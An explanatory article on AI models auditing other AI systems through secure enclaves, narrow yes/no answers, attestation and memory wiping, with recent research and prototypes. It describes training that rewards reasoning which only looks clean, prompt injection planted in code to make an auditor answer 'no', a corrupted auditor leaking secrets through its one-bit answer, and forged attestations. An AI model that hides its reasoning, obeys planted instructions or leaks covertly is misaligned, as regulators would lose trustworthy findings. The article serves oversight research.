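# AI systems as auditors of other AI systems: internal access, narrow answers and forgetting

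## What an AI auditor with internal access is, and why it should forget

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against a stated claim or standard. Human specialists usually lead it, but the evidence they need is often what the company most wants to keep private. Over the past two years, several research groups have worked on a way around this problem, in which an AI system would do the inspecting. It would have free access to another developer's model and records, answer only a question that both sides had agreed on in advance, and then forget everything it had read. An outsider could then check a safety claim without learning trade secrets.

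An AI auditor is an AI system that examines another AI system, or its developer's records, and reports a finding to someone outside. The audited party is the company or state whose model, code or records the auditor examines. The target model is the AI model being examined.

A regulator might want to know whether a lab trained its model on the model's own chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers read that text for signs of misconduct. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, reward code scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward code reads the chain of thought as well as the answer, training can favour reasoning that looks good over reasoning that shows what the model is doing, and the text becomes much less useful as evidence.

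This has happened. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in an April 2026 risk update that a technical error had exposed chains of thought (CoT) to reward code in about 8% of the reinforcement learning (RL) episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models. A footnote to that passage marks a redaction "for intellectual property protection". OpenAI found a similar fault in its own training and showed its analysis to an outside safety group before publishing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. But the published account left out the amount of RL involved because it was commercially sensitive. The reviewer considered this the most important missing fact, and wrote that the published evidence would not be convincing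 at all to a reader who assumed the worst of OpenAI.

Both labs reported on themselves, and a regulator can't rely on that. Suppose the lab in the example answers "no" and refuses to show outsiders its training code.

### Three kinds of access

To find out what the reward code received months earlier, as the regulator asks, an auditor needs the training code, the training data (the texts and tasks that the lab trained on) and the logs, if the lab kept them. The logs are the files in which the lab's machines store each episode with its score. The model's weights, activations and context window don't contain this record. The weights are a file of numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that fix how the model turns an input into an output. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model calculates from the weights and the input when it runs, so they change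 with every input. The context window holds the text that the model can take into account at one time, including its chain of thought so far.

Much of the vocabulary for access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which combines terms from software testing with new ones. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access, meaning the auditor could only send the model inputs and read its outputs. That is enough to run standard test sets and to try to provoke bad behaviour. In the example, the regulator could collect chains of thought, if the lab displays them, and look for any that are suspiciously clean. This would be weak evidence, because a clean chain of thought may come from a well-behaved model or from one whose training rewarded clean-looking text.

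White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. An auditor can then search far more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, revive harmful abilities that training had only suppressed, and study what information the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues gave the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Finding no political pandering in sample chats is some evidence that the model does not pander to its users' politics. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. Many levels of grey-box access fall between black-box and white-box access, such as access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word.

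They used "outside-the-box" access to mean access to everything around the model: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. The regulator needs this kind of access, and the AI auditor in the example needs the company's records most of all. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that a trained model alone gives no insight into its developers' process and reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits cover a company's internal deployment, information security and safety decisions as well as individual systems. Below, "internal access" means access to weights and activations and, where stated, also to training data, code and company records.

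The regulator's question is almost easy to answer with access to the records. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that someone who looked at 100 random inputs to the reward code, and knew what to look for, would likely have caught the 8% fault. If a fault is present in 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 independent random draws all miss it is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. Rarer faults take many more draws to find. An earlier Anthropic incident affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, 100 draws would miss the fault 99% of the time, and an auditor would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

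### Stronger audits, costlier leaks

How much deeper access helps depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they got and how far into the target model they could look. Looking inside hardly helped them measure whether a simple classifier treats two groups differently, but more queries helped a good deal. When the task was to catch a developer who answers one query with the model's response to another, auditors that saw only the model's final prediction did no better than chance, however large they were and however many queries they got. Auditors that could see more of the model's interior did better.

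Researchers scored auditors on how well they detected lies by large language models, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of lies from honest replies. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90, while one with only 100 transcripts and a single layer of activations scored 0.92. Internal access therefore allowed similar accuracy with far less data. But on kinds of lie absent from their training, even auditors with full access and all the data averaged only 0.67. None of the experiments covered training records. The case for access to those records is simpler, because the trained model does not contain the answer to a question about what happened during training.

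Cen and Alur argued that auditors should have black-box access at a minimum, and deeper access only where the question requires it, because each increase in access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. They compared black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to weights to inspecting every component. They also judged the training procedure, which the regulator's question is about, to be arguably the most valuable intellectual property.

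Leaked weights do a different kind of damage. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) explains that someone who holds the weights can run any number of queries and inspect the model itself, whereas a query service can limit both the number of queries and what they return. The owner also can't withdraw weights after release. If the model has dangerous abilities, the leak harms the public as well as the owner. The access that makes an audit useful therefore also makes a leak more harmful, and a lab that refuses to open its training code may have honest reasons as well as self-serving ones.

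Casper and colleagues reviewed the safeguards available for human auditors. The oldest is the contract. Financial auditors work under non-disclosure clauses, and US law also restricts their conflicts of interest. Auditors can also work in a secure room on the lab's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. A third option is a restricted interface that lets auditors run analyses on the lab's servers without being able to copy the weights. Such interfaces are hard to design because some outputs that look harmless, such as the product of certain weights and activations, may be enough to reconstruct part of the model.

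These measures work fairly well against an inspector who copies files, but much less well against one who remembers what they read. An inspector who has read the reward code knows how it works, and may take a job with a competitor the next year. Casper and colleagues replied that a lab's own staff may pose the greater risk here, since labs constantly recruit from one another. That is a fair point, though a lab chooses its staff but not the regulator's inspectors.

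### What changes when the auditor is an AI system

An AI auditor can read much faster than a human team, which would need weeks to get through thirty thousand reward-code inputs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, into a security breach by OpenAI's agents. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so METR's small team had AI do much of the reading. At the end, the team still had doubts about whether the AI had reported the contents correctly. Reading quickly does not guarantee sound judgement, and an AI auditor cannot lose a professional licence over a bad report.

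The other difference is that an AI system can go back to the state it was in before the audit. Reading does not alter a model's weights, so whatever an AI auditor picks up during an audit sits in its context window and in any files that its software saves. If someone deletes all of that, nothing from the audit persists in the auditor. This property is called statelessness. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) makes it one of three conditions for using a model as a trusted go-between, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists it among the security goals for running safety tests on secret models.

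An auditor restricted to answering yes or no still needs to forget, because the restriction covers only its answers in this audit. If it kept its memory, it could reveal something later in a session with looser rules, or carry knowledge of one lab into its examination of a rival. Shumailov and colleagues add that a model without memory cannot treat a party differently because of earlier dealings. The drawback is that a stateless auditor learns nothing from its cases unless people write the lesson into its instructions, whereas a human auditor who has seen a fault at one company knows to look for it at the next.

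### The proposal in five steps

No single source describes the whole audit in quite the form given here, but *Auditor in a Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing* (2026) comes close, and it includes a sample question about training on the chain of thought. An audit of the lab in the example would combine the parts as follows.

1. Agree the question. The regulator and the lab settle on a narrow question, meaning one fixed in advance whose permitted answers are few. Here it might be: "Did any reward code receive the model's chain of thought during training, yes or no?" They also agree on the auditor model, its instructions and the records it will read. The risk is a wording that lets a true answer mislead. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed a second exception besides the 8% error: filters with access to the chain of thought had screened some of the example transcripts used in training. A question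 about reward code would miss that, and a plain "yes" would not distinguish a fault in 8% of episodes from one in 0.01%.

2. Show the evidence. The lab loads its training code and logs into a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that outsiders cannot read. Even the operator of the machine cannot look in. (Many sources say "trusted execution environment", or TEE.) Before handing anything over, the lab can ask for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware saying exactly which code and model are running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it, and any change to the software changes the fingerprint. *Attestable Audits* extends the fingerprint to the model's weights. What an attestation cannot show is that the logs are genuine or complete. One reader of *Auditor in a Box* objected that a party who submits its own data can too easily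 tamper with it, and suggested letting the enclave query the lab's data centre directly.

3. Examine it. The AI auditor traces what each piece of reward code takes as input and samples episodes from the logs. It can also run an experiment that Redwood Research suggested for labs' own use: change the chain of thought in a stored episode, leave the rest alone, run the reward code again and see whether the score moves. The auditor may simply make a mistake, or fall for prompt injection, which is text placed in the audited material to steer the AI that reads it. A comment buried in the training code could tell it to answer "no".

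4. Release a limited answer. The auditor's conclusion passes through an output gate, simple fixed code that releases only a permitted answer, whatever the auditor writes. If the auditor produces three pages of explanation, or an injected instruction makes it recite the lab's source code, at most a "yes" or a "no" comes out. The gate has no means of telling a right answer from a wrong one, however, and small answers add up if the regulator may keep asking.

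5. Erase the rest. The enclave's software wipes the context window, the working files and its copies of the lab's records, and the auditor returns to its starting state. A copy may survive where nobody thought to look, in a cache or in the memory of a graphics chip, and proving that none has is difficult. Erasure also destroys the auditor's working notes, so a lab that disputes a "yes" has to ask for a second run on the same records.

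## The trusted-model proposal of 2025 and a working version of 2026

Two people who want to compare secrets without revealing them to each other can show both to a third person whom they trust. Often no such person exists, and since the early 1980s cryptographers have designed protocols that make the comparison without one. In January 2025 Shumailov and colleagues, a group at Google and Google DeepMind, proposed using an AI model as the trusted third party. Their proposal already included the prompt that both sides approve and the short list of permitted answers, which are both part of the five-step audit.

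Shumailov and colleagues began with the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without disclosing what they own. They agree on a model, a prompt that instructs it to output "first" if the first sum is bigger and "second" otherwise, a limit on the inputs (32-bit integers) and a limit on the outputs (only those two words). The model receives both fortunes, and each person learns one word. Cryptographers solved this problem long ago with methods that take less computation than running a language model. But Shumailov and colleagues were interested in questions that nobody can put into mathematical form, and the same four agreements would also work for those.

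### The setting and its three conditions

The formal setting comes from secure multi-party computation, the branch of cryptography that deals with joint calculations on private data. There are n parties, P1 to Pn, who hold private data x1 to xn. They agree on a function F and want the result y = F(x1, ..., xn). The result must be correct, and the calculation must be private, so no party learns about another's data. Any useful answer reveals something, so cryptographers take this to mean that no party learns more than the answer reveals. For the lab that may have trained on its model's chain of thought, x1 is the lab's training code and logs. The regulator need not contribute any private data, and F turns the records into "yes" or "no".

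In the proposal, an AI model replaces the protocol. It receives all the private data, computes F and returns y. Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for relying on it. The first is statelessness. The second is explicit information flow control, which means that the parties fix in advance what may enter and leave, and can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The output gate and the attestation both fall under this condition. The third is a trustworthy and capable model that computes F accurately enough to satisfy the parties and behaves as they expect.

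Privacy depends mostly on the wiped memory and the gate, while correctness depends almost entirely on the model. A corrupted model threatens privacy too, because it can leak information through its one-bit answer. It could answer "yes" whenever the lab's code contains a particular trade secret, regardless of what the regulator asked, and the gate would let the answer through.

Shumailov and colleagues imagined an ideal version in which an open model is built into a chip. The parties could X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, run it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power afterwards to clear its memory. Hardware in early 2025 was far from this ideal. Enclaves were small, and the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, by their account, had no mechanism to keep the chip's own memory confidential or to guarantee that no data carried over from one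 run to the next. An operator would therefore have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between runs.

### Two audits on paper

One of the proposal's examples is close to an AI audit. A regulator wants to check whether a business keeps its promise to protect customer data, for instance by never storing passwords unencrypted, but the owner doesn't want to reveal business secrets. They agree on a model and hard-code a prompt that tells it to output "YES" only if the business stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a breach. The model can read the code and the database but can't change them. The system releases only "YES" or "NO" and notifies both sides if the output is "YES".

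Read strictly, the instruction "YES only if there is a violation" does not require a "YES" whenever there is one, so a model that always answered "NO" would obey it. And if the system sends a notice only for "YES", the regulator can't tell a clean result from a crashed program or an audit that nobody ran. Sending a signed "NO" would fix this. Shumailov and colleagues accept that the wording problem is partly unavoidable. Human language is imprecise, so the parties may be unable to say exactly which function F they have agreed on, and without an exact F nobody can prove that the model computes it.

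Attestation also has a gap, because a software fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Anyone can read public software, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the attested one. But if parts of the software are secret, an outsider can learn only whether the unknown code has changed since an earlier check. For this reason, Shumailov and colleagues thought that a trusted model in an enclave would in practice have to be an open model running on open-source software. However, an open model also lets the audited party rehearse attacks on it.

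They suggested having a public model read any proprietary code. The user and the attestation provider write down the user's concerns, such as a worry that the code keeps copies of what people type. During attestation, the public model checks the secret components against that list, and its verdict becomes part of the attestation. They call this a "soft guarantee". The verdict is one model's judgement of what unfamiliar code would do, not a direct check of the bits like a fingerprint match.

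This private code auditor is the closest thing in the proposal to an AI system that audits another. It would suit the question about reward code well enough, since a language model can read code. Shumailov and colleagues also mention private models, but they do not describe how a model would inspect weights, which it cannot read like code.

### What cryptography can do instead

Where cryptographic methods work, they offer much firmer guarantees. Suppose two companies want to know how many age groups they both target, without naming the groups. Each writes its choices as a row of ones and zeros, so a company that targets the youngest two of five groups writes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The calculation becomes a circuit with one AND gate for each age group and an adder that counts the matches. In the usual two-party method, called garbled circuits, company A encrypts the truth table of every gate and sends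 the scrambled circuit to company B. Company B obtains the keys for its own row through a step that hides the row from A, then runs the circuit without seeing A's row. The companies need no third party. The guarantees depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve and, in some protocols for larger groups, on the members not colluding. The amount of computation grows with the number of gates.

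A zero-knowledge proof suits a different situation, in which one party, the prover, holds a secret and wants to convince others that a statement about it is true without revealing anything else. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) used such proofs to let a developer demonstrate a model's performance or fairness without releasing the weights. This works because a score on a fixed test set is exactly defined.

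Both methods require the question to be written as a circuit or an equally exact program. It is hard to see how anyone could write one for "Did any reward code receive the model's chain of thought?" The program would have to handle any code a lab might have written, including misleading variable names and text that passes through six files before reaching the scorer. A person or a language model can answer the question by reading the code. The only general way to put such a question into cryptographic form is to turn the language model itself into the circuit, which would then have billions of parameters.

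The resulting speeds are very low. Duddu and He report in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) that one multi-party system needed about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model, and another about eight. At five minutes a token, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would take about five weeks. A model of that size would also make a weak auditor. Most tests of such systems use models no larger than BERT, a small language model from 2018, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Newer designs are faster. *Maverick* (2026) describes one that hides a client's text from the server and generates tokens 10 to 12 times as fast as a competing system, provided that the masks hiding the text are prepared in advance.

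Zero-knowledge proofs have advanced more. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given reply came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, reports that FlashProve handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second on a single H100 chip and keeps the weights hidden. Solberg also lists a 2024 system that reached 13 billion parameters and took up to fifteen minutes per inference. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times the model's normal processing time for the same text.

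Proving what a large model answered is therefore no longer "infeasible", the word Shumailov and colleagues used in 2025. But that is not enough for an audit. Anthropic had in mind a user who writes the prompt and wants to know which model replied, whereas in an audit the model can be public and the text it reads is secret. FlashProve also works on windows of only 1,024 tokens, while many transcripts in METR's investigation ran to millions.

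Another limitation is that FlashProve and Sable prove the output of an integer copy of the model, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the hardware and the order of operations. The copy sometimes disagrees with the original. In the FlashProve tests that Solberg cites, the top choice for the next token differed at about 7% of positions in one set of texts and 9% in another. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the agreed model gave this answer to this input, and the answer could still be wrong.

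### An early test of capability

Shumailov and colleagues tested a model on a classic problem from the study of zero-knowledge proofs. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and a valid 3-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no two joined points match. The researchers generated a thousand random graphs with 5 to 25 points and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, whether a proposed colouring was valid. They told it not to write code. The model was right 35% of the time. When it answered "YES" it was right 83% of the time (its precision), but it answered "YES" to only 14% of the valid colourings (its recall).

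Together, these figures imply that about 73% of the proposed colourings were valid. A program that always printed "YES" would have scored 73% on both accuracy and precision, so a precision of 83% is only a modest improvement. The prompt may partly explain this result. Its instructions numbered the colours from 1 to 3, but its example used 0, 1 and 2, so a model that took the instructions literally would have rejected valid colourings.

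Shumailov and colleagues concluded that models weren't yet capable enough, and added that the models wrote correct code for the check more often than they performed it correctly themselves. That conclusion was reasonable at the time. But a few lines of ordinary code do this task perfectly, and the proposal is for questions that such code can't answer. The test also didn't cover privacy or forgetting, and it doesn't show what a model of late 2026 can do.

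### A version that runs

Shumailov and colleagues described an idea and some ways to build it. In September 2026, Duddu and He, of the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo in Canada, published a working system, which they call a trusted model environment. It runs on a server with Intel's TDX, which can hold a whole virtual machine in an enclave, and an Nvidia H100 chip in confidential mode. The parties must trust Intel and Nvidia, but not the server's operator or one another.

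The system answers questions about one party's document, finds the categories that several parties' private collections share, and answers questions from a private database. In one example, the document is a passage about Old English in which the owner has marked "Tyne", "Mercia" and "Early West Saxon" as sensitive. Another party asks from which language people translated literature into West Saxon. The system should reply "Latin" without revealing the marked words.

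This is a large departure from the 2025 examples. A gate that passes only "yes" or "no" can't pass "Latin", so something else must stop the model from quoting the document. Duddu and He start with latent adversarial training. An inner search nudges the model's activations at four layers, in whichever direction makes the secrets most likely to come out. An outer step then adjusts the model so that the secrets stay unlikely even under the worst nudge. Written out, training looks for the weights that minimise

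average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log(1 − P(secret | x, q, h + δ)) ] + β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

where x is the document, q the question, h the activations at a layer and δ the nudge, which may not exceed the size ε. P is the probability that the answer discloses a secret. The KL term measures how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from the original's, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Without it, training could remove the secrets by ruining the model.

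That mainly prevents word-for-word leaks. A second model, Qwen3-8B, reads every answer before release to catch hints and paraphrases. If this monitor finds a secret, or if its verdict is unreadable, another run of Qwen3-8B rewrites the answer without the secret. Otherwise, the answer goes out unchanged.

Duddu and He also guarded against leaks through timing. A language model produces tokens one at a time, so an observer who can't read an answer can still estimate its length from how long it takes to generate. That length can reveal the size of the overlap, because a long list of shared categories means a large overlap. Their system therefore generates a fixed number of tokens for every answer (48 for a single question) and strips the padding afterwards.

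The monitor reopens part of this gap. In Duddu and He's timings, an answer that passes the check takes about 11 seconds in all, and one that needs rewriting takes about 40. Unless the enclave releases every answer after the same total time, anyone who times the answers can tell when the model had been about to reveal something. The problem would be bigger for an AI auditor that reasons for as long as it needs. If its "yes" could arrive in any of 1,024 distinguishable time slots, the timing could reveal ten bits in addition to the one bit in the answer. A leakage budget, the largest number of bits that an audit's answers can reveal, therefore means little unless the arrival time is fixed too.

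### Chained attestations

Each answer comes with signed evidence of its origin. The enclave computes a hash, which is the kind of fingerprint described earlier, and signs it together with a nonce, a random number that the recipient picked for this request. The nonce stops anyone from passing off an old signature as a new one. The signatures build on one another:

1. Model. The enclave hashes the weights once, when it starts up, and signs the result.
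2. Input. It hashes and signs each party's private data. Outsiders see the hash and never the data.
3. Inference. It hashes the prompt, the model signature, the input signature and the answer together, and signs that: Sign(Hash(prompt, input signature, model signature, answer), nonce).
4. Monitoring. It signs the monitor's verdict together with the inference signature, and does the same for a rewritten answer.

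Swapping the model or editing the document afterwards invalidates every later signature. In the lab's case, a regulator could confirm that the agreed auditor model, under the agreed prompt, had produced this "no" from records whose hash the lab had published beforehand. If a whistleblower later produced different logs, the hash would also prevent the lab from claiming that the auditor had seen them.

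*πCreds* (2026) describes a related system that does more to check its input. Its enclave logs in to a bank's or hospital's website with the user's help and fetches the documents itself, so the user cannot alter them. A language model then reads the documents, and the enclave signs a claim. This works because the bank has no stake in the claim. But an AI company's training logs come from the company's own servers, so fetching them directly would show only which server sent them.

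Duddu and He write that the hashes reveal nothing about the private data. This holds for long, unpredictable files, but if the data is short or guessable, anyone can hash guesses until one matches. A rival with a stolen copy of the lab's training code could also use the published hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents both, and Duddu and He mention this remedy for another part of the system.

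The database task adds a signed statement, which an auditor could well use. The system reads every record in a fixed order, notes anything relevant, and signs a statement that it has read them all. With ordinary retrieval, an observer who saw which records the system opened could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time, compared with 5% for the full scan. Without a full scan, a lab that stored its own logs could see which files interested the auditor. But full scans are slow. At Duddu and He's two to three seconds per record, the 30,000 reward-code inputs that a search for rare faults might require would take between 16 and 27 hours, and they consider more than 100,000 records prohibitive.

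### How well it kept secrets

For the document task, Duddu and He used SQuAD, a public collection of reading-comprehension questions. They took 250 passages with five questions each and kept 100 passages for the final test. The task on shared categories used 250 Wikipedia abstracts, and the database held 1,000 passages. They tried three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and attacked each with prompts optimised to extract the secrets. The table shows the results for document questions. An answer counts as a leak if it repeats a secret word for word, and answer quality measures overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

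| Model | Leaks under attack, unprotected | After training | After training and monitoring | Answer quality, unprotected | Answer quality, fully protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 18% | 1% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 11% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57% | 16% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

With every protection on, no model leaked in more than 5% of answers on any task. Quality also held up, except that gemma-2-9b's score for finding shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Scores on unrelated general-knowledge tests fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Training alone sometimes increased leaks. When attackers asked gemma-2-9b to describe or spell out secrets from the database, it leaked 61% of the time before training and 89% after, and the rate fell to 5% only when the monitor was added. The monitor sometimes failed too, missing a quarter of OLMo-2-7B's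 leaks in the shared-categories task.

The low rates for hints and paraphrases are somewhat suspect because Duddu and He used the same language model, Qwen3-8B, as the monitor and as the judge of whether an answer gave a secret away indirectly. The judge will probably miss any hint that the monitor fails to recognise.

The secrets were also limited to what a Microsoft tool could find by looking for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. Anything the tool missed could not count as a leak, so the true leak rate may be higher, as Duddu and He acknowledge. They removed every question whose correct answer was a secret. An AI company's secrets are more likely to be ideas, such as how a reward is calculated. An idea has no fixed wording to search for, and the answer to an auditor's question may well depend on it.

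The overhead is small compared with that of cryptography. Running a model in an enclave adds less than 7% in the earlier benchmarks that Duddu and He cite, and hardware attestation added about 0.1% to the document task. Hashing the weights took about a minute and was done once. The monitor slowed the system most, adding 8.6 seconds to answers that otherwise took two or three.

An AI auditor restricted to "yes" or "no" could do without most of these safeguards, because its gate makes word-for-word leaks impossible. The training and the monitor would matter if a regulator wanted a written explanation with a "yes", and a leak rate of 1% per answer might then be too high for a lab whose whole method fits in a paragraph. Duddu and He also left out parts of the proposal that an audit needs. Their six requirements do not include statelessness, and they did not test whether anything stays in the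 machine after a run. None of their tasks involved examining a model or a company's code, and they mention audits by regulators only as a possible application.

### Leaks and forgeries in the enclave itself

An attacker who can't read an enclave's memory may still learn from side channels, such as how long an operation takes, how much power the chip draws or what it radiates. The time a processor takes for a cryptographic operation can be enough to work out the secret key. Shumailov and colleagues expected trusted-model systems to have the same weakness. Duddu and He addressed answer length and reading order but placed side-channel attacks on the enclave itself out of scope.

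Other attacks target the attestation. A group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could silently divert a connection meant for a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. The protocol checks which software is running but not where the server is, as SC Media reported in *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the attack. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's enclaves that lets a malicious host read protected memory or forge valid attestations.

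Intel's TDX, which Duddu and He relied on, has a similar problem. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small, cheap circuit board that sits on a server's memory connection and blocks chosen writes, so the machine keeps using old data as if it were new. They used it to switch an enclave into debug mode and forge its attestations. Such a forgery undermines the whole chain of signatures, which can be trusted only if the signing key is in a genuine enclave.

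DDRop requires someone to open the server and spend minutes fitting the board. A lab that fears leaks would prefer to host the enclave on its own premises, but this gives physical access to the party with the strongest motive to forge a "no". If the regulator hosts it instead, the regulator's staff can open the machine that holds the lab's code and logs.

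## Auditor in a Box: a signed plan, a sealed computer and a one-bit answer

One way around the hosting problem is to put the enclave on a machine that neither side owns. Auditor in a Box, a prototype that Roy Rinberg, Ben Penchas and a collaborator released in 2026, runs in an enclave provided by an outside company, Tinfoil. Neither the lab nor the regulator can get at the hardware, but both have to trust whoever runs the data centre.

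Duddu and He protected secrets by training a model to answer freely without giving them away. Rinberg and his colleagues instead use an ordinary open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and rely on a document that both sides sign before any data moves.

### The signed plan

The document, called a plan, fixes the inputs, the processing steps and the output. Each step is either a short Python program or a call to a language model. Both sides sign the exact text of each program. For a model call, the plan specifies which model to use and includes a "constitution", a written standard that the step has to meet.

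In the developers' example, a user uploads her chat messages, and a fictional lab called OpenBrain may ask what share of them concern work. A model first compares the lab's question with the published monitoring policy and returns VALID or INVALID. If it returns INVALID, the process stops. Otherwise the model sorts the messages. A fixed program then scans the result for personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three, so that no figure describes only one or two conversations. After a final policy check, the lab receives the totals.

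Before sending anything, each side checks the enclave's attestation, then encrypts its data with the enclave's public key. Only the enclave has the private key that can decrypt the data. The enclave runs the steps in order and sends each side the output the plan assigns to it.

The attested fingerprint has to cover everything that could change the result. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a setting or a start-up option can change what a program does without changing the program itself. If the measurement leaves such settings out, an operator can defeat the attestation without breaking any cryptography. The security firm Trail of Bits found such omissions to be a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's private AI service. Tinfoil addresses the problem by including a configuration file in the measurement. A small program runs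 first, enforces the file and adds the graphics chips' own attestations to the report.

One side writes the prompt, the other edits it, and they go back and forth, a little like drafting a contract. Agreeing is harder because neither side can try the prompt on the other's real data. The prototype therefore has a tool that shows, on sample data, how often a given wording raises false alarms and how often it misses real cases. A regulator asking about chains of thought would need this tool, since a slightly different definition of "reward code" could change the answer from "yes" to "no".

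The developers assume that the two sides distrust each other. Each may try to learn more than the agreed output or make the system deviate from the plan, but neither wants to get caught. Neither can read the other's data, watch the intermediate steps or change the plan alone. Both can download the auditor model and experiment on it for as long as they like. The developers also assume that the enclave works as its maker promises and that the model classifies ordinary material correctly.

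Some of the defences only leave a record of cheating, so a good deal depends on whether the parties want to avoid getting caught. Such a record might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but probably not a government that has already decided to break a treaty.

The prototype runs its example plans from start to finish in a real enclave, but it isn't ready for real secrets. Anyone can sign in to the demo as both parties and see each side's data, and a reboot may lose everything. No hostile party has yet tried seriously to break it.

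The published example uses Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters and is small for a job that might involve tracing a lab's training code, but a larger model could be used. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests on Tinfoil's platform in which GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, ran on eight graphics chips in confidential mode.

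### Watching customers without reading their messages

In the first use the developers propose, a lab checks its customers' records rather than being audited itself.

AI companies scan conversations for signs of misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. The scanner is a model with a written description of what to look for, and customers can't see that description. Replacing "bioweapon synthesis" with "political affiliation" would turn the scanner into a tool for political surveillance. Some business customers have therefore insisted on zero data retention, under which the company deletes each exchange after processing it.

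But deletion keeps the lab from noticing anything that develops slowly. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation could come from an honest engineer, but together they may point to a planned attack.

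Rinberg and his colleagues suggest keeping the logs but making them unreadable to the lab. The enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes one. The lab encrypts every conversation with the published key and stores only the encrypted text. To look for misuse, the lab sends the enclave the encrypted logs, the signed plan and a question. The enclave checks that the question is within the agreed scope, decrypts the logs internally and releases only the permitted output. The group's 2026 workshop paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, stresses that the enclave never runs out-of-scope questions and that any change of scope needs new signatures from both sides.

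The scope check is the weak point. In the example plan, a language model decides whether a question is in scope, so the guarantee depends on that model's judgement. A request to flag "groups planning to release harmful material" might pass as a question about weapons and then flag whistleblowers. The parties could avoid this by signing the exact question, as they do with the programs, but the lab would then have to show what it looks for to all its customers, including any who want to evade it.

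This use also gives up part of the forgetting. The model keeps no memory between runs, but the logs remain, and the developers acknowledge that this is no longer zero retention. To prevent a leak, the enclave locks the private key needed to read the logs to one chip and one exact version of the software. Destroying that key makes all the logs unreadable at once. The lock also complicates maintenance, because a security fix changes the software's fingerprint, and the repaired version can't open earlier logs unless someone has arranged a safe handover of the key. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the challenges of such architectures.

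The two largest American labs have since announced commercial systems with a similar aim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with its model Fable 5, because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Many regulated firms found this hard to accept. In the new system, the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account, where Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. Anthropic is phasing it in from autumn 2026, and in the meantime lets eligible customers use its Fable models without data retention.

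OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which content stays with the customer, or on OpenAI's servers under keys the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, the rollout began on 22 September.

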